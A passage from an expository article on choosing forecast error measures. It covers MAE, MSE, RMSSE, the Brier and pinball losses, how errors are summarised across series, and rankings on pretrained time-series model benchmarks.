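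The organisers of the M5 competition faced this problem in 2020. Entrants had to forecast daily unit sales at Walmart for the next 28 days, for 30,490 combinations of product and store, many of which had long runs of zeros. The previous competition, M4, had used a variant of MASE and a symmetric percentage error. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that absolute errors would have given better scores to methods that forecast close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. The organisers therefore chose RMSSE, which squares the errors and, unlike percentage and relative errors, could be computed safely for every series. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, uses RMSSE rather than MASE for the same reason.

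RMSSE targets the mean only approximately, because it takes a square root for each series before averaging across series. With a single forecast per series, the root would undo the square, leaving a scaled absolute error, and the best forecast in the example would be 0 again. With 28 independent days per series, the best constant forecast is about 3.96, close enough to the mean of 4 for practical purposes. An analyst who has only one or two forecasts per series and wants to target the mean should average the squared scaled errors across series and then take the root.

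A measure with the right target can still be unreliable in other ways. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) found that M5's evaluation setup ranked methods less consistently across similar datasets than other measures did.

### Yes-or-no events

The same arithmetic applies to the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow. Code the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let the forecaster believe that the probability of rain is $p$. For a reported probability $x$, the expected absolute error is

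$$p(1-x) + (1-p)x = p + (1-2p)x$$

This is another straight line. The best report is 0 when $p$ is below one half and 1 when it is above, and never the forecaster's actual belief. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

which is lowest at $x = p$. The mean of these squared errors is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts.

Suppose it rains on 3 of 10 days, and one forecaster reports a 30% chance of rain every day while another always reports 0%. The mean absolute error is 0.42 for the first forecaster and 0.30 for the second, so it favours the one who never reports any risk of rain. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, favours the first forecaster, at 0.21 against 0.30. Absolute error is therefore the wrong choice for probabilities. For quantities such as sales or temperature, either measure may be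 suitable, depending on the consequences of an error, which target the user needs, and how the errors are distributed.

### What an error costs

If the firm with ten products pays the same amount for every tonne of error, its total cost is proportional to MAE. If it can cover small errors from stock but has to charter trucks for large ones, the cost rises faster than the error, and squared errors may approximate it better.

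The firm should choose method B even if the cost of an error rises only slightly faster than in proportion to its size. If an error of size $\lvert e\rvert$ costs $\lvert e\rvert^k$, method A, with its single 20-tonne miss, is cheaper than method B only while $k$ is below about 1.09, whereas squared error corresponds to $k = 2$. A rough estimate of what a 20-tonne miss costs, compared with ten misses of 2 tonnes, would help this firm more than any general argument about error measures.

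Often the direction of the error matters more than its size. Running out of a product may cost three times as much per tonne as having too much of it. Balancing the two costs as in the derivation for the median, the cheapest amount to stock is the quantile

$$P(Y \le x) = \frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}} + c_{\text{over}}}$$

where the two $c$'s are the costs per tonne. With a ratio of three to one, this is the 75% quantile. For the product that sells 0 or 10 units, the shop should stock 10, while MAE favours a forecast of 0 and MSE a forecast of 4. In that case the firm should score its stocking forecasts with an asymmetric measure, the pinball loss, which multiplies the errors on the costlier side by a larger weight.

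In finance too, the usual error measure doesn't match what errors actually cost. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke compared the accuracy of investment return forecasts with the performance of portfolios built from them, using measures such as the Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe asset, per unit of risk). They derived an error measure that adjusts for risk and showed that RMSE is a special case of it only under quite restrictive assumptions.

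### Which target the user needs

Even when nobody knows the cost of an error, or one forecast serves many decisions, it is often clear what kind of number the user needs. A user who will add forecasts together needs means, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. The same is not generally true of medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two products, each with the same skewed demand with mean 2 and median 1.678. The two medians add up to 3.356, but the median of total demand is 3.672 if the products' demands are independent, 3.420 if they tend to rise and fall together, and 3.828 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The mean of total demand is 4 in all three cases, which equals the sum of the two means.

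In M5, the organisers calculated forecasts for stores, states and the whole company by adding up the forecasts for individual products. If teams had submitted medians for slow-selling products, many of those forecasts would have been zero, and the totals would have been too low. An annual budget calculated by adding up monthly median forecasts has the same problem.

A median is the better answer for a user who wants a number that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Someone asking when a delivery will arrive may want this, and a small chance of a very long delay would make the mean later than most actual deliveries.

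The target is lower still for percentage errors. In the two-product example, a forecast of 0.693 for one product, about a third of the mean, gives the lowest expected absolute percentage error. The target is unclear for the symmetric percentage error used in M4, and *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) gives this as another reason to avoid that measure.

### How the errors are distributed

The remaining ground comes from statistical inference. Hodson asks which of several models most probably generated the observed data, assuming that the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of $n$ errors is

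$$\log L = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

and if it is a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L = -n\log(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert e_i\rvert$$

The first formula depends on the errors only through the sum of their squares, and the second only through the sum of their absolute values. So the model with the lowest MSE is the most likely one if errors are normal, and the model with the lowest MAE is the most likely one if they follow a Laplace distribution. For other distributions, some other measure would be better than either. Hodson's alternatives include transforming the data (the logarithm of streamflow, for instance, is often close to normal) and using a likelihood that fits the observed errors.

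The ten-product example shows how much the comparison can depend on the assumed error distribution. After fitting the scale separately to each method's errors, B is 150 times as likely as A under the normal distribution. Under the Laplace distribution, A is 1.7 times as likely as B, which is very weak evidence. If each method gets the distribution that suits it better (Laplace for A, normal for B), B is about nine times as likely. With only ten errors, I wouldn't rely on any of these figures to describe the tails, but they show that A's lead on MAE carries much less weight than B's lead on RMSE.

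Hodson wrote partly in response to a long dispute in the earth sciences. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error. A later article in Eos argued that measures based on squares "erratically overestimate" a model's average error, so most models are more accurate than their RMSE suggests. Chai and Draxler (2014) defended RMSE in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*. According to Hodson, they consider RMSE optimal for normal errors but not inherently superior, recommend using several measures together, and favour discarding outliers.

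Willmott and Matsuura are right about how to describe errors. A reader who takes A's RMSE of 6.60 for a typical miss will be wrong on all ten products. But RMSE only "overestimates" the average error if the reader wanted to know the average absolute error. MAE is easier to interpret, but that doesn't make it the better way to choose between two forecasts, and Willmott and Matsuura's objection has little bearing on that choice. Chai and Draxler's defence of RMSE also applies less widely than it may seem, because it depends on the errors being normal, and discarding the outliers removes the evidence that they aren't. I agree with Hodson that the choice between the two measures is a false dichotomy.

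### Where the grounds conflict

The conflict is sharpest for intermittent demand. The firm needs a forecast of average demand, but on such data the forecast with the lowest MAE may be zero. The occasional large errors are therefore not reason enough to prefer absolute errors, even though absolute errors suit distributions with heavy tails.

The likelihood argument doesn't really support MAE here. The normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric around the forecast, so under either assumption the mean equals the median and the choice of measure doesn't affect the target. But errors in forecasting intermittent demand are strongly skewed. A good statistical model of such demand would put a separate probability on zero, and its likelihood would match neither measure. Hodson notes that exponentially distributed quantities, such as daily rainfall, tend to produce errors resembling a Laplace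 distribution, and suggests MAE as a reasonable first choice for them. That may be fine for comparing rainfall models, but someone who adds up daily forecasts to estimate how much water will reach a reservoir needs forecasts of the mean, and should score them with squared errors.

Cost and target can also conflict within one company. A shop that pays equally for each unit too many or too few does best with the median, but head office needs the mean because it adds up the same forecasts to plan its purchases. On skewed data, no single number meets both needs. The company can issue two forecasts, scoring the median by absolute error and the mean by squared error, or it can forecast the whole distribution and let each user take the number they need.

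I would start with the cost of forecast errors if anyone can estimate it, since it determines the best target. Otherwise, the intended use should determine the target. The shape of the errors should decide between MSE and MAE only when the errors are roughly symmetric, because both measures then have the same target and the shape affects how reliably each can detect the better method in a limited sample. With symmetric, heavy-tailed errors, MAE will usually be the steadier of the two.

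### Fitting a forecast to the measure that will judge it

If each measure has its own target, it seems to follow that forecasters should fit their models with the same measure that will be used to evaluate the forecasts. According to *Exponential smoothing* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1991), Zellner argued for this in 1986. In *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition, Kolassa makes the related argument that forecasters should start from a probability distribution and extract the point forecast that suits the measure.

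Fildes and Makridakis rejected matching in 1988 because people use a single forecast for many purposes, which makes matching impractical, and because there was little evidence that it would change how methods compare. Makridakis and Hibon then tested it on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, using three versions of exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weights recent observations more heavily than old ones. They fitted each version with five measures, including absolute, squared and cubed errors and the median absolute percentage error, and tried up to seven ways of setting the starting values.

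For the simplest version, the choice of measure hardly mattered: the average percentage error on later data stayed between 16.7% and 17.1% across all the combinations. Matching did not consistently help either. For the version with a damped trend and the usual starting values, fitting with squared errors gave a lower mean absolute error on later data than fitting with absolute errors (12.2 thousand against 13.4 thousand). These averages pool raw errors from series on very different scales, so a few large series may account for the gap, but they show no sign of an advantage from matching.

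Fitting with a median was the exception. In the case with the largest gap, Holt's method, which projects a trend forward, had an average percentage error of 20.8% after fitting with squared errors and 30.5% after fitting with the median. A possible reason is that fitting with a median needs more data to be accurate, and many business series are short. In Rousseeuw's analysis, the error of an estimate that minimises a median shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, whereas the error of an average shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four.

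Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, asked whether forecasts suffer when a model is fitted with one error measure and evaluated with another, and whether the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods. Their large empirical study found only small discrepancies between measures, especially within the same category, such as percentage or scaled errors.

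These findings are compatible with the theory, because the penalty for reporting the wrong target depends on how skewed the distribution is. The table gives that penalty for a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly. The mildly skewed case comes from *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023).

| Distribution of the outcome | Extra MAE from reporting the mean | Extra MSE from reporting the median |
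|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0% | 0% |
| Mildly skewed (Bracher and colleagues) | about 2% | about 4% |
| Exponential | 6% | 9% |
| Daily asset value (Gneiting) | 13% | 15% |
| 0 with probability 0.6, otherwise 10 | 20% | 67% |

The penalty is probably too small to notice among other sources of error when a product sells hundreds of tonnes a month and its errors are roughly balanced around the forecast. But it is larger than most differences between competing methods when a product sells on two days out of five. Of the 415 teams that beat the strongest benchmark in M5, 166 did so by 5% or less. M5 was the first M competition to include intermittent series, so the tests on M-Competition data were unlikely to include the cases where matching matters most.

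The effect of the fitting measure also depends on the model. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, and the measure only adjusts the weights. If demand is either 0 or 10 and averages 4, the forecasts will usually average about 4 whichever measure is used, so changing the measure can't turn them into medians. Gardner gave Makridakis and Hibon a similar explanation, that the fitted parameters compensate for different measures and starting values. By contrast, a flexible machine-learning model with enough data will forecast means if trained on squared errors and medians if trained on absolute errors. In their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that compare methods by MAE after training the proposed method on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors. On skewed data, the proposed method can then win without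 being any better at forecasting.

Bracher and colleagues describe a real case in which matching the forecast to the score changed the result. The ViEWS competition asked teams to forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in African countries, on a logarithmic scale. One of its scores was the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong direction. No submitted model beat a forecast of no change on that score, and most teams had optimised their models for squared error. Bracher and colleagues built a simple probability distribution from the last nine months of data and took two forecasts from it, the mean and the value with the best expected score under the competition's measure.

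| Forecast | MSE | Competition's directional score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the distribution | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Number chosen for the directional score | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

Both forecasts came from the same nine months of data. Only the forecast made for the directional score beat the no-change forecast on that score, but the forecast made for squared error had the lower MSE.

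An analyst comparing finished forecasts often doesn't know whether the forecasters were aiming for means or medians. Comparing the average forecast with the average outcome can help. If the outcomes are skewed towards high values and a method's forecasts are too low on average, it may be reporting medians. Scoring it with squared errors would then penalise it partly for not forecasting the mean. The analyst can ask the forecaster for means, or retrain the model on squared errors, before concluding that the method is worse.

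## Summarising errors across many series

So far each of the ten products has had a single forecast. In a real comparison each would have many, perhaps 24 monthly forecasts, and the analyst has to summarise the errors twice. Summarising over time gives each method one score per series, and summarising those scores across series gives it one score overall. The two steps can use different operators, because the operator over time determines which forecast scores best on a series, while the operator across series determines how much each series counts.

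### First over time, then across series

Suppose the firm collects 24 months of forecasts, and each product's error is the same size every month. Method A misses by 2 tonnes on nine products and by 20 on the tenth, and method B misses by 4 tonnes on all ten. Each product's RMSE then equals the size of its error. The firm can average the ten RMSEs, or it can pool all 240 squared errors and take the square root of their mean.

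| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | 6.60 | 4 | B |
| Mean of the ten products' RMSEs | 3.8 | 4 | A |
| Pooled MAE | 3.8 | 4 | A |
| Mean of the ten products' MAEs | 3.8 | 4 | A |

An analyst could call either of the first two rows "the RMSE", and they favour different methods. The pooled version gives extra weight to bad products as well as bad months, while the mean of RMSEs gives extra weight only to bad months within a product. If every series has the same number of forecasts, the identity that links RMSE and MAE applies here too:

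$$\text{pooled RMSE}^2 = \left(\text{mean of RMSE}_i\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\text{RMSE}_i)$$

The pooled RMSE is therefore never the smaller of the two, and a large gap is a sign that a method does much worse on some series than on others.

Averaging the MAEs of the individual series gives the same result as pooling all the absolute errors, provided that every series has the same number of forecasts. Otherwise, pooling gives more weight to series with more forecasts, so a product with 24 forecasts counts twice as much as one with 12.

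Medians are more delicate, because the order of the two stages can change which forecast scores best. Take a large number of products whose monthly sales all follow the exponential distribution from the previous section, with mean 1 and median 0.693. One forecaster always reports the median. Another always reports 0.347, the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half the probability. With long records, their scores are:

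| Measure | Forecast of 0.693 | Forecast of 0.347 |
|---|---|---|
| Median across products of each product's MAE | **0.693** | 0.761 |
| Median of all the single errors | 0.481 | **0.347** |

Over a long record, each product's MAE settles near the expected absolute error, which is lowest for the median forecast. Taking the median, arithmetic mean or geometric mean of these MAEs across products can't reverse that, because lowering every product's MAE never raises any of the three. But a median of individual absolute errors skips the averaging within each product, so its target is the midpoint instead. A firm that wants median forecasts and a ranking that resists a few erratic products should therefore compute each product's MAE first, then take the median across products.

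This works only if each series has several forecasts. With one forecast per series, the MAE is that forecast's absolute error, and the two rows of the table become the same measure. In this example, a dozen forecasts per product are enough to bring the best forecast close to 0.693.

### A ratio of averages or an average of ratios

It is also safer to summarise errors before dividing by a benchmark's errors than after. Suppose a method misses one product by 5 tonnes in each of four months, while the naive forecast misses by 10 tonnes in three of them and by 0.1 in the fourth. The average of the four monthly ratios is 12.9, which makes the method look far worse than the naive forecast. The ratio of the total errors is 20/30.1, or 0.66.

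*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) uses the ratio of totals for this reason. It scores forecasts of the next day's electricity prices, wind and solar generation, and demand in six European market zones. For each series, it adds up a model's errors over all days and divides by the same total for a naive forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. A single day on which the naive forecast was nearly right then has little influence on the score.

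Across series, a ratio of totals has a drawback that it doesn't have within one series, because adding up raw errors brings the differences in scale back. Suppose a method's MAE is 90 tonnes on a large product, where the benchmark's is 100, and 2 tonnes on a small product, where the benchmark's is 1. The ratio of totals is 92/101, or 0.91, but the average of the two ratios is 1.45. Writing $r_i$ for the method's MAE on series $i$ divided by the benchmark's, the two are connected by

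$$\frac{\sum_i \text{MAE}_i}{\sum_i \text{MAE}_i^b} = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i^b}{\sum_j \text{MAE}_j^b}$$

So the ratio of totals is an average of the series' ratios, weighted by each series' share of the benchmark's total error. The large product has 99% of the weight. That is correct if a tonne of error costs the same on both products, and the method then does save 9%. But the ratio is almost no guide to how the method would do on a new small product. Genov and colleagues give every series equal weight, and they point out that their standings therefore don't reflect which series account for most of the energy.

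### What each summary across series rewards and hides

The table shows what happens to A's overall score when its MAE changes on some of the ten products. The win rate is the share of products on which A has a smaller MAE than B.

| Change in A's MAE | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean | Win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2 | 2.52 | 90% |
| Tenth product, from 20 to 10 tonnes | 2.8 | 2 | 2.35 | 90% |
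| One other product, from 2 to 1 tonne | 3.7 | 2 | 2.35 | 90% |
| All nine other products, from 2 to 3.9 tonnes | 5.51 | 3.9 | 4.59 | 90% |

The arithmetic mean falls by the same amount for every tonne of error removed, whichever product it comes from, so it suits a firm for which every tonne of error costs the same. It also shows clearly when a forecast fails on one product. But one product can determine the ranking, even after scaling.

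The median doesn't change when A's worst error halves. The insensitivity to extreme values that gives it a high breakdown point also hides failures. It measures how a method does on a typical product, which is useful when the tail consists of bad data but a poor guide when the tail consists of products that the firm still has to stock. Davydenko and Fildes object to the median of percentage errors on similar grounds, since it is insensitive to large errors even when they aren't outliers. An upper quantile across series would show failures that the median misses.

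The geometric mean falls by 6.7% in both the second and the third row. With $m$ series, multiplying one series' error by $k$ multiplies the geometric mean by $k^{1/m}$, whatever the error was before, so equal percentage reductions count equally. This is sensible for a general claim about methods, because halving the error on a small series is as much of an achievement as halving it on a large one. It is not sensible for the firm's budget, because the first improvement saves 10 tonnes and the second saves 1.

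The win rate hides the most. In the last row, A's errors nearly double on nine products and its win rate is still 90%.

### Why ratios call for a geometric mean

Davydenko and Fildes use an example to show that the arithmetic mean of relative MAEs can favour whichever method is the benchmark. In their example, a method's MAE is half the naive forecast's on one series and twice the naive forecast's on another. The arithmetic mean of 1/2 and 2 is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the naive forecast. If the analyst makes the method the benchmark instead, the ratios become 2 and 1/2 and their mean is still 1.25, so the naive forecast now looks 25% worse than the method. The geometric mean is 1 with either benchmark.

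The choice of benchmark can also change the order of two other methods. Suppose method P has MAEs of 1 and 4 on two series, and method Q has 2 and 2.5. Against a benchmark with MAEs of 1 and 4, the mean ratio is 1.00 for P and 1.31 for Q. Against a benchmark with an MAE of 2 on both series, it is 1.25 for P and 1.13 for Q. The better method depends on a benchmark that nobody intends to use. With geometric means this can't happen, because the benchmark's errors $c_i$ cancel when the analyst compares methods with errors $a_i$ and $b_i$:

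$$\frac{\left(\prod_i a_i/c_i\right)^{1/m}}{\left(\prod_i b_i/c_i\right)^{1/m}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/m}$$

Because of this cancellation, dividing by a benchmark does not make the geometric mean any less sensitive to very small errors. If a method's errors on four series are 0.001, 10, 10 and 10, their product is 1, so their geometric mean is also 1. By this measure, the method beats a rival with an error of 2 on every series, even though the method's errors are five times as large on three of the four. The arithmetic means are 7.5 for the method and 2 for the rival.

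Limiting the ratios can correct this. In *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) replace any relative error below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100 before taking the geometric mean. With the rival as the benchmark, the four ratios are 0.0005, 5, 5 and 5, and their geometric mean is 0.5. With the limits it is 1.06, so the rival wins. However, once a ratio reaches a limit, the ranking can depend on the choice of benchmark. Even with the limits, moving one ratio from 1 to 0.01 in a set of 100 tasks lowers the geometric mean by 4.5%, more than the gap between many competing models.

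Averaging over time first also helps, because a series' MAE is tiny only if nearly all its forecasts are nearly exact, whereas a single error can be tiny by luck. Averaging first also affects the comparison when two methods' error distributions differ in shape. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods on one series. The first has errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom), and the second has normal errors with the same variance, so their expected squared errors are equal. The first method's expected absolute error is about 0.80 times the second's, but the geometric mean of its single absolute errors is only about 0.69 times the second's. This is because the heavy-tailed distribution has more errors close to zero, which pull the geometric mean down sharply. Computing each series' MAE first and using the geometric mean only across series gives 0.80, the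 correct ratio for a firm whose costs are proportional to the size of the error.

### Expert adjustments to product-level forecasts

This combination, an MAE within each series and a geometric mean across them, comes from a dispute over whether experts improve forecasts by adjusting them. In many supply chain companies, software produces a forecast for each product and experts then adjust it. Studies of these adjustments had reached conflicting conclusions. In some, the adjustments improved the median percentage error but worsened the mean percentage error on the same data.

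Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined monthly forecasts from the consumer-goods manufacturer whose low sales had often pushed percentage errors above 100%. Its experts had changed 69% of the 6,882 forecasts, mostly upwards. MASE was the obvious alternative to percentage errors, but Davydenko and Fildes found two faults in it. If $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$ and $r_i$ is the method's MAE divided by the naive forecast's past MAE, then

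$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

MASE is thus a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios. It overrates the benchmark, as in the example of 1/2 and 2, and it can become very large when the naive forecast's past error on a series is small. They proposed the average relative MAE, or AvgRelMAE, which keeps the weights and replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{adjusted}}}{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{software}}}$$

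Both MAEs now come from the same months, so a value below 1 means the adjustments reduced the error on average. The weights matter because a ratio from a short record is less reliable. Suppose adjustments cut the MAE by 10% on a product with 30 forecasts and raised it by 20% on a product with 10. The AvgRelMAE is 0.97, a slight improvement, but without the weights it would be 1.04.

By this measure, the experts' adjustments improved accuracy on average. The median percentage error also showed an improvement, but the mean percentage error suggested that the adjustments made the forecasts worse, even after trimming. The first result supports the adjustments for a company whose costs grow in proportion to its errors and which values a given percentage gain equally on every product. It doesn't establish that the total error in units fell, since a geometric mean can improve while the forecasts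 for the largest products get worse.

The data also show why each series' MAE has to be calculated before taking a geometric mean across series. The software's forecast was exactly right 47 times, and the adjusted forecast 61 times. Each of these cases puts a zero in the numerator or denominator of a relative error, so a geometric mean of single relative errors would have needed special treatment for all of them. A series' MAE, however, is zero only if all its forecasts are exact.

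The first objection to MASE, that it overrates the naive benchmark, applies only when an analyst compares a method's MASE with 1 and concludes that the naive forecast is better. It does not apply when MASE is used only to compare two methods, because both have the same denominators. The second objection still applies, because series with a small past naive error get a very large weight, which alone can decide a ranking.

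### Ranks and win rates

An analyst can also ignore the sizes of the errors and record only which method did better on each series. The simplest such measure, Percent Better, is the share of cases in which one method beats another. Outliers can't distort it, and it doesn't depend on scale. Davydenko and Fildes criticise it for ignoring the size of the improvement and giving confusing results when two methods often produce the same forecast. At the manufacturer, the experts left 31% of forecasts unchanged. If they had improved 60% of the forecasts they did change, Percent Better would have been only about 41%, wrongly suggesting that their changes did more harm than good. Shchur and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a tie as half a win for each method.

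With more than two methods, leaderboards usually report an average rank, an average win rate or an Elo rating. When every method runs on every series, all of these give the same order. If a method ranks third out of five on a series, it beats two of its four rivals there. In general, the average win rate $W$ of a method among $M$ methods follows directly from its average rank $\bar{R}$:

$$W = 1 - \frac{\bar{R} - 1}{M - 1}$$

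These benchmarks compute Elo ratings from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each method $i$ a strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that method $i$ beats method $j$ to $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo ratings give the same order again. The fitted strengths make each method's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so a method with more wins must have a higher strength. When a leaderboard shows all of these columns, their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation of the ranking.

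All of them also depend on which other methods take part. Suppose A beats B on six products out of ten, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. The firm then enters a method C, a slightly worse copy of B that comes just behind it on every product. A is now first on six products and third on four, so its average rank is 1.8, while B's is still 1.6. B has overtaken A although neither method's forecasts have changed. This can easily happen, because developers often enter several versions of one model. Genov and colleagues warn that near-identical entries take wins from each other and from everyone else.

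The direct comparison between A and B doesn't change, because A still beats B on 60% of products. But direct comparisons don't always produce a ranking. With three methods and three series, the first method can beat the second on two series, the second can beat the third on two, and the third can beat the first on two.

Ratings have one advantage when methods ran on different days. Genov and colleagues found that one pretrained model had a relative error of 0.511 over all eighteen of its days and 0.443 over the last nine, because some days were harder than others. A rating compares models only within a day and uses shared opponents to link models that never ran on the same day. The drawback is again that the size of a win doesn't count. On wind and solar, a model that Genov and colleagues trained on two years of data beat the grid operators' own forecasts in only 44% of cases, yet its total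 relative error was about the same.

### Benchmarks of pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2024, much of the work on comparing methods across series has concerned pretrained forecasting models, which are trained on large collections of series from many fields and then forecast new series without further fitting. Their benchmarks combine hourly electricity prices, weekly sales and yearly emissions, so the error summary must work across very different data. Most benchmarks now use the geometric mean of relative errors, often with average ranks or win rates.

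In fev-bench, each task's score is an average of scaled errors over its series and test periods. Shchur and colleagues divide this score by that of a seasonal naive forecast, limit the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and take the geometric mean across the 100 tasks. One minus the result is the "skill score", the average percentage reduction in error. The table shows their results for selected models on forecasts of nine quantiles, scored with a scaled pinball loss.

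| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |

The first three models rank in the same order by win rate and by skill score. The next three are FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS by win rate, but their order is reversed by skill score. TabPFN-TS wins less often than the other two but reduces the error by more on average. The same reversal appears for point forecasts, so it isn't specific to quantiles.

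AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, has the most striking results in the table. Its win rate is slightly above that of LightGBM, a machine-learning method, and well above the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6%. Yet its average relative error is 27% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's. It must have failed very badly on some tasks, which a user who looked only at win rates would not see. Relative errors at the upper limit of 100 on five tasks, with ties with the baseline on 95 others, would produce almost the same average. Its skill score for point forecasts is slightly positive, at 2.3%, so the failures are mainly in its quantile forecasts.

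TIME, a benchmark by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), has 98 tasks from 50 datasets. It uses the summary method of GIFT-Eval (Aksu and colleagues, 2024), which divides a model's average error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. Qiao and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because it is less sensitive to outliers and because a model's results cancel out if it is twice as good on one task and half as good on another. They also publish average ranks for the twelve models they tested. For probability forecasts, the top five models are in the same order by either measure, but VisionTS++ rises from eleventh by geometric mean to eighth by average rank, while Sundial drops from ninth to eleventh.

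The choice of what counts as one unit can matter as much as the operator. When Qiao and colleagues took geometric means over individual series instead of tasks, the rankings changed. Moirai 2.0 is fifth for point forecasts when every task counts equally. When every series counts equally, it is third among series with weak trends and tied for third among those with strong trends. This is probably because three datasets of processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud supply 4,677 of the 6,625 individual series (about 71%) but only three of the 98 tasks. A ranking over series therefore mostly reflects performance on cloud computing data.

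Weighting tasks equally has the opposite effect. In fev-bench, a task that consists of one series of German electricity prices counts as much as a task with 30,490 series of Walmart sales. Qiao and colleagues call the right level for equal weights an open question. It has no general answer, because it depends on the data the user wants to forecast. Someone who forecasts retail sales should look at the retail tasks and ignore the overall score.

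Large errors can still worsen a method's geometric mean. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could improve forecasts by reading about relevant events. In one of their methods, a language model uses such text to revise the forecasts of TimesFM-2.5. Among 13 methods, the revised forecasts came fourth by average rank, one place ahead of the originals, but sixth by geometric mean, two places behind them. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker geometric means of their revision methods to a wider spread of errors and more severe outliers.

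On the EnergyBench website, readers can choose to summarise errors across series with the mean, the median or the geometric mean. EnergyBench's published tables use the geometric mean, partly because it penalises a model that fails on one series. Shchur and colleagues also chose the geometric mean, partly because it limits the influence of outliers. Both reasons are valid, since a failure on one series affects the geometric mean more than the median and usually less than the arithmetic mean.

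Two entries show how much the operator can matter. One is a linear regression that uses weather forecasts and other outside data. The other is the version of Timestral, a pretrained model from Mistral AI, that uses only each series' own history. The first four columns give their published errors relative to the weekly naive forecast, and the last three combine those four numbers in different ways.

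| Entry | Price | Wind | Solar | Demand | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.474 | 1.514 | 0.61 | **0.37** | **0.44** |
| Timestral | 0.318 | 0.541 | 0.686 | 0.613 | **0.54** | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The two entries ran on partly different days, so the table can't settle which is better, but it is clear why the summary measures rank them differently. The regression has the lower error on price, wind and solar, but on demand its error is 51% higher than the naive forecast's. That failure has little effect on the median, and in the geometric mean the large gain on wind offsets it. A grid operator who needs a single system for all four quantities has good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here. One who can use a different model for each quantity doesn't need to combine the columns, and would use the regression for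 price, wind and solar and Timestral for demand.

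## When large misses must count

Sometimes one large error matters more than all the others together. A power company that badly underestimates demand on the coldest day of the winter may have to cut off customers, however good its other forecasts were. The usual advice for such cases is to average the squared errors.

Suppose a quantity is 100 on one day in a hundred and 0 on the others. One model forecasts the 100 exactly but is off by 1 on each of the remaining days. Another always forecasts 0.

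| Measure | Catches the spike | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | **0.99** | 100 |
| MAE | **0.99** | 1 |
| MdAE | 1 | **0** |

The catch gives the first model a large lead on MSE and a very small one on MAE, but the model does worse on the median. If its ordinary errors grew from 1 to 1.02, it would lose on MAE, but it would keep its lead on MSE until they exceeded 10. So the advice works here, at least for a model that gets the day right.

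MSE heavily penalises small errors in timing. A model that forecasts the spike one day late, and is otherwise perfect, misses by 100 on two days. Its MSE is 200, twice that of the model that never forecasts a spike. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. If a warning that is a day off would still be useful, the analyst can score forecasts of each week's highest value instead of each day's value. This removes the penalty whenever both days fall in the same week.

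### Spikes that nobody can foresee

If every day has the same 1% chance of a spike, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, which is 1. Over a hundred days with one spike, its MSE is

$$\frac{99 \cdot 1^2 + 1 \cdot 99^2}{100} = 99$$

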